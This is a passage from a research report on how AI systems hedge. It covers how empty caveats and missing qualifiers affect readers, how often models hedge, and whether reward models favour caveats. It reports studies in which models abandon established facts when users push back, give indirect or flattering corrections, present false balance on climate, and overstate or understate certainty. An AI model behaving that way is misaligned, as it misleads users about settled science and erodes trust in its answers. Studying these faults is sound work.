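Readers moved against the AI in 19.3% of all trials, including some where the AI supported their view and they became less sure of it. Misreading was one cause. Readers who mistook the AI's position moved against it 75% of the time, compared with 13% for those who understood it. But misreading explains little of the difference between hedged and plain answers. Hedged answers produced 124 more moves against the AI but only 28 more misreadings, which would account for about 17 of the 124 at the rates above. In most of the remaining cases, readers presumably understood the answer and trusted it less because of the hedge.

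Hedged answers moved readers less towards the AI's view, which is a drawback when the AI is right. The average reader of a hedged answer still moved towards that view, however, and the combined results don't show how much of the reduction came from facts and how much from opinions. Readers may also have good reason to discount an opinion whose author sounds unsure.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), expressed the AI's confidence in percentages instead of words. People tried to identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its stated confidence averaged 70%, people adopted its advice 57% of the time and their accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points. When it averaged 60%, they adopted its advice 40% of the time and their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points.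 Overstating its confidence at 80% also reduced the gain, to 7.2 points.

Only 12 of the 42 people who worked with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, and gave them feedback on its performance. This time 32 of 42 people recognised the underconfidence, but they trusted the AI's predictions less and still rejected too much good advice. Telling readers that a system hedges too much may therefore not stop them from rejecting good advice.

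If frequent hedges lower readers' trust in an AI, they could also make readers doubt later answers that contain no hedge. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people who trusted an AI less rejected its correct advice more often, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90 across tasks. But Park and colleagues found no clear effect of tone on trust, at least after a single explanation.

### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

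Whether hedging helps readers depends on which answers are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle. A person sees the target pattern and describes the piece to place next. An AI sees the 24 available pieces and tries to pick the right one. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may pick the wrong one without either of them noticing.

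The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded moves from such games, and asked whether they would accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to explain. Each person saw one of five versions of the AI's messages:

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
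| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on no right ones | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, people accepted wrong moves 78% of the time, about as often as right ones. Adding a description lowered acceptance of wrong moves to 57%. The best-placed hedges lowered it further, to 36%, and left acceptance of right moves nearly unchanged. However, the researchers placed these hedges knowing which moves were right, which no real system could do.

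A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty. To test this, Poelitz and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that each piece was the intended one. They added a hedge when the probabilities were at least about as spread out as an even split among four pieces. This produced hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. About 69% of the hedged moves were therefore wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well.

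Readers accepted 49% of the 13 right moves that were hedged by mistake, down from 87% when the same moves were shown with the description but no hedge. This is a rough estimate because there were so few moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. For the 29 wrong moves that the model correctly hedged, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Of every 100 moves in this puzzle, about 36 were right and 64 wrong. Compared with the description alone, the perfectly placed hedges would make people accept about 13 fewer wrong moves and 2 fewer right ones. The model's own hedges would make them accept about 4 fewer wrong moves and 7 fewer right ones. Neither of those last two changes was statistically significant, but they show how hedges that people take seriously can turn them away from more right moves than wrong ones.

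People may also have taken a missing hedge as a sign that the move was right. They accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model failed to hedge, compared with 56% when no moves had hedges. But the evidence is mixed, because acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37% with the perfectly placed hedges.

A puzzle about coloured pieces is very different from an explanation of the seasons. Players can compare the described piece with the one they asked for, but few students can check an explanation against the evidence. The share of right answers is also very different. In the puzzle, a simple uncertainty rule hedged roughly 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones. If an AI system hedged at those rates while getting 98% of elementary science questions right, it would hedge 12 wrong answers and 441 right ones out of every 1,000 answers. A system would presumably be unsure less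 often about elementary science, but most of its hedges would still fall on right answers unless it were much better at spotting its own mistakes.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have added speculative caveats to AI explanations of settled science and then measured what readers understood. Steyvers and colleagues came closest. One of their questions was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The carts must then have the same velocity, because they move as one object. But when the researchers told a model to sound unsure, it added the false, speculative caveat that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction".

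The experiment measured how likely people thought the model's answer was to be right and which answer they then chose, but not what they understood of the explanation. Its main results also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how such caveats affect readers on settled questions. The data are public, so someone could easily check how people rated the hedged answers that were correct. But that still would not show whether people understood why the carts share a velocity, or whether they thought physicists disagreed about it.

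Other studies don't fill the gap either. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) studied how AI models, rather than human readers, interpret hedged answers about open research questions. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026), which is about AI feedback for language learners, treats the question of how to distinguish appropriate uncertainty from evasiveness as open.

A suitable experiment could give people AI explanations of 10 or so settled phenomena that many adults only half understand. Each explanation would come in five versions that differ by one sentence:

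| Version | Added sentence in the explanation of the seasons |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Neutral | "The Earth takes about 365 days to go round the Sun." |
| Doubt about the science | "Scientists may still be debating other causes." |
| Doubt about the system | "I am not certain that this explanation is right." |
| Grounded caveat | "The distance to the Sun also varies, but this has only a small effect." |

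The neutral version is needed because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers made people more confident even when the extra text didn't help them judge the answer. Comparing the neutral version with the two kinds of doubt would separate the effect of the caveat from the effect of an extra sentence. Comparing the two kinds of doubt with each other would show whether readers distinguish "I am unsure" from "scientists are unsure". The grounded caveat would show whether readers can learn a true qualification without losing confidence in the main claim.

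After reading, people would answer several kinds of question:

- How likely is it that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons?
- Out of 100 astronomers, how many think that something else is the main cause?
- What, if anything, are scientists unsure about here?
- If the Earth's axis stood upright, would Europe still have a warm summer and a cold winter?

The first two questions measure belief and perceived consensus. In the third, readers explain in their own words what the caveat meant to them, which would show whether they had extended a doubt about a detail to the whole explanation. Only someone who understands how the tilt works can answer the last question correctly. A student might get it right and still think that half of all astronomers reject the explanation, so researchers should report each result separately.

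The researchers should also test people again a week later, without the text. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that people did better on a task while an AI was helping them, but afterwards did no better than they had before the help. If readers learn nothing lasting from an explanation, a caveat can't make them retain less, so a pilot study should first check that people learn from the version without the caveat.

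Earlier research on human speech found mixed effects of hedging on learning. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) summarizes findings that children learned fewer new words from a speaker who hedged, but students solved more problems when their peer tutors hedged. It also reports that adults were more likely to remember hedged details of a story, though less likely to repeat them to someone else. A caveat could therefore make an explanation more memorable and still leave readers less sure of it.

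The experiment should include some explanations of open questions and a few that contain mistakes. If every explanation were correct and its topic settled, the experiment could show only the harm caveats do, because readers would have no errors to catch. Half the participants could also learn beforehand that the system adds caveats routinely, whatever the topic. If the caveats then lost their effect, as the questions drawn from a fishbowl did, the effect would depend on readers assuming that the system had a reason for adding them.

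The experiment would have to be large. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. An effect of 0.5 would need only 63 people per group. An effect of 0.12, the average that Guo and colleagues found for the effect of reported disagreement on attitudes, would need about 1,090, or 5,450 for all five versions. Having each person read several explanations would reduce the number. But people who see one empty caveat after another may learn to ignore them, so the researchers should also analyse the first explanation each person reads on its own.

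Researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter, since a small study that found no significant difference would prove little. Suppose a large study found that readers who saw "scientists may still be debating other causes" estimated nearly the same agreement among astronomers as readers of the neutral version, and understood the explanation equally well. The claim that such caveats mislead readers would then be much weaker.

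## How often AI systems hedge, and on what

The earlier calculation used an invented rate for the reflexive writer, who attached a caveat to 60% of settled claims. Real rates seem to depend heavily on the task. AI systems use more vague expressions of doubt than people do in essays on arguable questions, and they often correct users' mistakes indirectly. But they give most of their wrong answers to factual questions without hedging, and they tend to drop qualifiers when they summarise research.

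None of these studies sampled ordinary explanations of settled science and checked whether each caveat had a basis, which would directly test the premise that empty caveats are common. They examined essays, quiz answers and rewritten sentences, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### Essays on arguable questions

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 AI-written essays with 75 texts by human experts and 75 by human non-experts. The human texts came from magazines, newspapers, think tanks and blogs, and all dated from before November 2022, so few if any of the writers could have had help from AI. GPT-5.1 wrote 31 of the AI essays, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 12.

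Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from performed ones. A genuine marker adjusts the strength of a claim or points to the evidence for it, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy". A performed marker sounds doubtful without identifying anything in doubt. Bakhshi's examples include a sentence calling a relationship "deeply nuanced" and the sentence "It depends on how one defines causation".

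| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Bakhshi's ratio | Genuine markers for each performed one | Texts that end with the question open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 5.0 | 2.7% |
| Human non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.172 | 3.1 | 8.0% |
| AI systems | 0.242 | 0.114 | 0.217 | 2.1 | 24.0% |

Performed markers, the hedges that give readers no information, appeared in roughly one in nine sentences of the AI essays, twice the human rate. Counting both kinds of marker, the AI systems hedged only slightly more than the experts, with 0.36 markers per sentence compared with 0.34.

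Bakhshi's ratio combines the two counts. For a text with *g* genuine and *p* performed markers per sentence, it is

ratio = g / (p + 1)

The separate counts of genuine and performed markers are more useful than the ratio. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a text has no performed markers, but it also means that doubling *p* from the experts' 0.057 to the AI systems' 0.114 only raises the denominator from 1.06 to 1.11. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the genuine markers, and it ranks the AI essays above those of the non-experts. Dividing the average *g* by the average *p*, as in the fifth column, puts the AI essays last. Bakhshi also treats a ratio above 1 as the sign that genuine markers outnumber performed ones, but no group's ratio comes close to 1, even though genuine markers are more frequent on average in all three groups.

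The endings differ even more. Of the 75 AI essays, 18 ended by leaving the question open, compared with 2 of the 75 expert texts. Bakhshi suggests that models may have learned to use phrases like "remains an open question" whether or not the evidence is inconclusive.

These figures don't reliably show how often caveats are empty. A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not formally check them against human judgements. The prompt included instructions to take a clear position but also to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never received. Bakhshi thinks the prompt reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it, and only an experiment with different prompts could settle that. The topics also included philosophy of mind, ethics and technology policy, where an open ending is often justified.

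The labels also depend more on a phrase's form than on its basis. "It depends on how one defines causation" is a grounded caveat in an essay about causation. "Scientists may still be debating other causes" contains a "may", so the same scheme could well count it as genuine. Bakhshi found a stylistic habit. Comparing raw AI output with edited magazine prose probably doesn't fully explain it, because the non-experts, some of whom published on the blogging site Medium, had the same low rate as the experts.

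### Answers to factual questions

In late May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions for *Wrong with Confidence*: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, they asked about the tribe of "this chief" without naming Geronimo. Two raters marked which answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

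| Form of the question | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Key detail missing | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Both | 11.1% | 24.7% |

The larger fault here is too little hedging. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the models hedged wrong guesses about incomplete questions hardly more often than other wrong answers. The hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged answers. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged only 17.5%.

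Hedging on 8% of right answers is far below the reflexive writer's 60%, and far below the roughly 45% of right moves that a simple uncertainty rule flagged in the puzzle about coloured pieces. A system that got 98% of elementary science questions right and hedged at the table's rates for complete questions would hedge about 80 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Most of its hedges would still be on right answers, but a student would see a hedge on only about one question in 12.

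The true figure could be lower, because the questions were hard (39% of the answers to complete questions were wrong) and models probably hedge less on easy ones. It could also be higher, because the prompt asked for concise answers, which leave little room for caveats, and the raters did not count weaker qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges. The hedges they did count, such as "I think", mostly express the system's own uncertainty, so the figure does not measure how often a model suggests that scientists are unsure.

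Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. The answers included a safety warning 91% of the time when the user gave no identity and 94% when the user claimed to be a physician. The rate rose to 99% when the user began with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even if the question was about ladders or grease fires. These warnings look routine, which may be why users often think AI systems add many caveats. But a safety warning doesn't express doubt about the science, and it is the main point of an answer about bleach and ammonia.

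### Settled science and sceptical users

The study most relevant to this report's premise, Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), is evidence against it. Cheon collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some prompts concerned an established fact, and others stated a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon also varied what users revealed about themselves: nothing, concern about the issue, mild scepticism about the science, or strong scepticism.

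Another model scored each answer for false balance from 0 to 3. The scores stayed near zero whether or not the user was sceptical. Cheon had expected the models to express more doubt to sceptical users, which would have suggested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Instead, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones, while its hedges and its phrases suggesting two sides did not clearly increase. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same item, it found the answer to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time. Qwen also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

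Vaccines were a partial exception, in one model only. Llama asserted the consensus more strongly when a sceptical user repeated a myth about the climate (a rise of 0.133), but less strongly when the myth was about vaccines (a fall of 0.050). The fall is small, but it means Llama rebutted vaccine myths less firmly for the users most likely to believe them.

Cheon's result is good evidence that these models do not routinely present settled science as debated, but weaker evidence that they avoid single clauses that suggest doubt. Cheon concedes that the scale from 0 to 3 was coarse, and an answer that explains human-caused warming correctly in five paragraphs and then adds "though some questions remain" might still score 0. The choice of topics may also have affected the result. People have argued in public about climate change, vaccines and evolution for decades, so the models' training texts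 presumably contain many firm statements of the consensus. Fewer people have had reason to state the consensus on less disputed topics, such as the cause of the seasons. The models tested were also small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial ones behave the same way.

At least one commercial system seems to have behaved differently. The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views* summarises a news report on a version of Grok that treated climate change as a matter of "perspective" and often cited discredited views to balance mainstream science. According to the summary, Grok's developers had adjusted it to seem more politically neutral. This is outright false balance, but the summary gives no count of answers, and it describes a deliberate change to one product rather than a general tendency of AI systems.

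### Roundabout corrections

An AI system can also cast doubt on settled science by responding too gently to a false claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The false statements came from a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for papers on the topic mentioned the statement only in passing.

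When users asked for resources, the models pushed back against the false statement in 65% of their responses. Typically, less than half of those responses rejected it explicitly. The rest used indirect phrases, such as saying that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all responses to requests for resources, 29% mixed pushback with praise or agreement, as did 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models rejected the statement explicitly more often when users asked directly whether it was true, so the indirectness does not simply reflect a lack of knowledge.

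Calling a plainly false statement an oversimplification implies that it is partly right, and "increasingly" implies that experts once took it seriously and that some still do. By the argument from relevance, readers will infer a disagreement that doesn't exist. An empty caveat on the true statement has the same fault, but not all of the indirect phrases do. In another example, translated from Hindi, the model writes that it would like to correct one small thing, which readers can easily recognise as politeness.

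The researchers then showed responses to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese, and asked them to rate the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only responses with an explicit rejection reliably moved people towards the right view. English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 29% of the time after an indirect correction and 47% of the time after an explicit one. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that first agreed with the statement and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect.

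This adds to the evidence that hedges change what readers believe, here on matters that were largely settled. But the researchers used real responses instead of adding hedges to a fixed text, so the responses may have differed in ways other than hedging. Hedging also can't be the whole problem, since even explicit rejections failed more than half the time. When asked for resources, the models wrote about 47 lines on average and gave only two or three of them to the correction, so many readers may have missed it.

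### Summaries and paraphrases

When AI systems work from someone else's text, the usual complaint is that they remove caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human-written ones, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

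A summary can overgeneralise without sounding more certain, for example by omitting that a study included only older men. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked at certainty itself. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rewriting it changes its certainty by

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

The researchers estimated the sign of δ by having GPT-5.4 mini compare each pair of texts in both orders, without telling it which was the original. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from X-ray reports.

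Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its apparent certainty in 38 to 64% of cases. Most of them raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of the medical sentences more often than it raised it. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

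Belem and colleagues asked larger models to rewrite the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. They published the share of findings whose certainty changed and the share whose certainty rose. The difference is the share whose certainty fell, which gets less emphasis than the rise but matters more for empty caveats.

| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain | No clear change |
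|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 31% |

All three models made at least a fifth of the findings sound less certain, and GPT-5.4 did so twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Which fault is more common depends on the model and on how confidently the original stated the finding. Excluding GPT-5.4 nano, the five smaller models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative findings and lowered the certainty of 20 to 50% of the most confident ones.

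Some of this movement is unavoidable, because sentences near one end of the certainty scale have more room to move toward the other. Some of it may also be noise. People agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain, although GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than the typical person did. A less certain version may also be more accurate, for example when a news story adds "researchers say" to a scientist's confident claim about a single new study. The table shows that models readily add doubt to confident sentences, but because the findings were not settled claims, it doesn't show that the doubt is unwarranted.

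The models added much less doubt when they worked from longer texts. Given whole academic abstracts, they raised the certainty of 11 to 23% of the claims and lowered that of only 2 to 4%. These figures are more tentative, because Belem and colleagues did not check them against human judgements as they had for single sentences. But they are consistent with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that qualifiers tend to disappear when a model condenses a paper.

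AI systems can also omit caveats from answers that are not summaries. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark. Its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But several models gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, and some gave outdated figures or policies as if they were current. These answers lacked caveats about where the rule applied or how old the system's knowledge was. Both caveats would have had a clear basis, and someone checking their rights could lose out without them.

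### How prompts and pushback change the rate

A user can change how much an AI system hedges with a one-sentence instruction, but it is hard to make the hedges more appropriate this way. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their paraphrasing prompts to preserve the meaning, avoid invented content and keep the original level of certainty. Averaged over models, this cut the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. About 70% of the improvement came from fewer paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original. The share that sounded less certain fell only from about 24% to 21%.

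*Pushback in a Haystack* tried a simpler method, which was to make each answer begin with the words "Wait a minute". The models then challenged false statements more often, in some cases as often as when users asked directly whether a statement was true, but they also challenged more true ones. The models pushed back less against a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. Giving more weight to a textbook is sensible when a claim is unfamiliar, but less so when the model would call the statement false if asked.

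A user's disagreement can affect an AI system's answer more than the wording of the first question. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages and found that the best ones answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) puts the accuracy in English at about 90%.

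This seems to contradict Cheon, whose models mostly became firmer with sceptical users. One difference is that Cheon's main experiment put the scepticism in the user's first message, whereas in the UNESCO report users objected to an answer they had already received. Cheon also ran a smaller test with five rounds of increasing scepticism, ending in talk of conspiracy. Llama's assertions of established facts weakened by 0.38 points, with some falling from the highest score to the lowest, but its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50 points. Qwen weakened overall and Mistral became firmer. The test had few items, but it suggests that a model can be firm in its first answer and weaken later in the conversation.

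A system that abandons a fact when a user pushes back misleads more seriously than one that adds a needless caveat, but the two problems affect different users. The user who pushes back already doubts the science, and the system confirms that doubt. The needless caveat goes to a student who had no doubts and only asked why there are seasons. The 90% accuracy on climate questions is somewhat reassuring for that student, although a correct answer can still contain a needless caveat.

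### Where caveats are excessive and where they are missing

| Kind of text | Models tested | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on arguable questions | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vague doubt and open endings |
| Replies to requests that contain a false statement | GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five others | Indirect or mixed corrections |
| Answers to hard factual questions | Five open-weight models, May 2026 | Too few hedges on wrong answers |
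| First answers on climate, vaccines and evolution | Three small models from 2024 or earlier | Little false balance |
| Single findings rewritten as news | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Certainty raised or lowered, depending on the model |
| Summaries of research | Ten models up to 2025, five more in 2026 | Missing qualifiers |

AI systems hedge too much most often when they write at length in their own words about something arguable, or have to contradict the user. They are most likely to leave out a necessary caveat when it is specific, such as the group that a study covered or the country where a rule applies. The same systems may have both faults because a vague caveat fits any topic and requires no information about the evidence, while a specific one requires keeping track of a detail. Training may also reward both faults, as the next section discusses.

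An explanation of the seasons falls between a factual answer and an essay. Its content is factual, and needless hedges seem to be rare in factual answers. But a chatbot often writes several paragraphs and a closing remark, as in an essay, and a phrase like "remains an open question" fits easily into a closing remark. On this evidence, probably only a minority of first answers about settled science contain empty caveats, though that could still be a large number given how many questions people ask. Nobody has shown that chatbots add them as often as the reflexive writer does.

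The two faults can also cancel out in a count of hedges. If a system drops "in mice" from its account of a study and ends with "though the full picture is complex", it has replaced a caveat that readers needed with one they did not. The total would look normal, just as the AI essays and the expert texts had nearly the same number of markers per sentence.

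## Whether training rewards needless caveats

A common explanation for needless caveats blames RLHF, in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. It has three steps:

1. The people who compare answers tend to pick the one that looks more careful or balanced.
2. The reward model learns this preference and gives extra credit for caveats.
3. The language model learns to add caveats whether or not a claim needs them.

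Each step needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires asking raters to choose between answers that differ only in a caveat, because an answer that looks careful is often better in other ways too. Testing the second requires scoring the same pairs with a reward model, and testing the third requires counting the caveats on settled claims before and after training. The best evidence so far is about the second step, and most of it contradicts the explanation.

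### How a slight preference can grow

RLHF can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The best possible result under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a caveat adds δ to the score of any answer, then

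odds of a caveat after training = odds before training × e^(δ/β).

Suppose raters choose the answer with the caveat 55% of the time. The reward model's formula then gives δ = 0.2. If the original model added the caveat to 5% of its answers, the share rises to 28% when β is 0.1, but only to 7% when β is 0.5. If raters instead choose the caveat 45% of the time and β is 0.1, the share falls from 5% to 0.7%. Training rarely reaches this optimum, so real changes would probably be smaller, but a preference too weak to notice in a few dozen comparisons could still matter.

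In a simulation reported in *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a mixture of two rewards, one for following instructions and one for a stylistic habit unrelated to quality. When the habit was hedging, the model learned to hedge too much. Models trained on such mixtures also followed instructions less well. Because the researchers built in the reward for hedging, the simulation shows that a model will hedge if rewarded for it, but not that real reward models favor hedging.

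A needless caveat could also earn a reward that no rater intended. Viswanathan and colleagues found that popular reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. For the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. A reward model this erratic could easily add or subtract a little for a closing remark that makes the answer neither better nor worse.

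The data that reward models learn from can contain similar accidents. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models acquire harmful preferences, included a harmless set of 1,000 pairs of answers as a control. In that set, the preferred answers averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43, but the preferred answers were also longer, at 138.5 tokens (words or fragments of words) compared with 107.2. The preferred answers therefore had 4.4 hedge words per 100 tokens and the rejected ones 4.1, so most of the difference comes from length. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favour hedges even if the raters only preferred fuller answers.

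### Reward models and "I'm not entirely sure"

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, reported the first finding against the second step. They used RewardBench, a standard test for reward models made up of pairs of answers, with one marked as better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 and attached a random rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

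The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse answer of its pair. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

Leng and colleagues also made the comparison that the third step requires, but for confidence ratings rather than caveats. They asked two language models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Training shifted the ratings from a wide range to mostly high ones.

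Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested words instead of numbers. They gave five reward models short answers to questions from four sets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Each answer came in a direct version, "The answer is …", and a hedged one, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible combinations like this:

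r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

All five failed the last comparison: they scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, although a hedge on a wrong answer at least gives readers some warning. When the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy, meaning how often they scored a right answer above a wrong one, fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge lowered the right answer's score so much that a direct wrong answer often scored higher.

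Three of the five models come from the same family and share a training procedure, so the five results are not fully independent. All five models are also public, and four are at or near the top of the public rankings, but the reward models behind commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are not public. Still, the results agree with those of Leng and colleagues, who used different reward models and a different way of expressing confidence.

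Fein and colleagues could also remove much of the penalty. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gave a direction, *p*, that stands for hedging. They then subtracted the part of each answer's representation that lay along it:

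h′ = h − (p · h) p

After this correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher on questions where they could not. The models had apparently already contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general bias against hedges had masked it.

Some critics of RLHF worry about this dislike. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters penalise answers that admit ignorance, so models learn to sound as if they know. One example is a chatbot that tells a customer when a package will arrive although it has no access to shipping data. The paper is a philosophical argument with no new experiment on raters. It shares a premise with the explanation of needless caveats, that raters reward whatever makes a good impression, but reaches the opposite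 conclusion about what models learn. We therefore can't tell from the premise alone whether caveats gain or lose points.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the science

These studies contradict the broad claim that RLHF rewards any sign of doubt. They provide much less evidence about the clause "though scientists may still be debating other causes". In both tests, the doubt was about the answer itself, and Fein and colleagues put it at the start of a short reply. The clause usually follows a full explanation and attributes the doubt to other people.

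A rater could easily dislike a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure," which suggests that the writer may not know the subject, but like a remark about an ongoing debate, which suggests that the writer knows the subject well enough to follow the research. In Jensen's 2008 experiment, readers found scientists more trustworthy when the scientists disclosed the limitations of their own work. Raters might respond the same way to an answer that appears to disclose the limitations of a field.

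Reward models may instead have learned to penalize words such as "may" and "might" in general, in which case the closing remark would lose points too. Fein and colleagues have published their code and data, so someone could look into this quickly by checking whether adding the remark about debate moves an explanation along the direction they found for hedging. The result would only be suggestive, because they derived that direction from short answers, not from explanations with several paragraphs.

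If the two kinds of doubt do differ, training could also teach a model to present its own uncertainty as uncertainty in the field. This could happen if the model loses points for "I am not sure" but not for "scientists are not sure." This is speculation, but the outcome would be particularly bad because readers would lose a caveat about the system that might have been grounded and get an unfounded one about the science.

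### A paired comparison

The deciding test is fairly cheap, because it can start without any participants. Researchers could take several hundred correct explanations, some of settled claims and some of open ones, and add one sentence to each. In one version the sentence would be a remark that scientists are still debating the matter, and in the other a neutral fact of the same length. For each reward model they would then calculate

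δ = r(explanation with the remark) − r(explanation with the neutral fact).

The other version needs a neutral fact as long as the caveat because length also affects reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model scored longer answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Without the neutral fact, a researcher could mistake an effect of length for an effect of expressed doubt.

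| δ on settled claims | δ on open claims | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive and about as large | The reward model pays for the remark whether or not it is needed |
| Zero or negative | Positive | The reward model can tell when the remark is needed |
| Negative | Negative | The reward model penalises this doubt as it does "I'm not entirely sure" |

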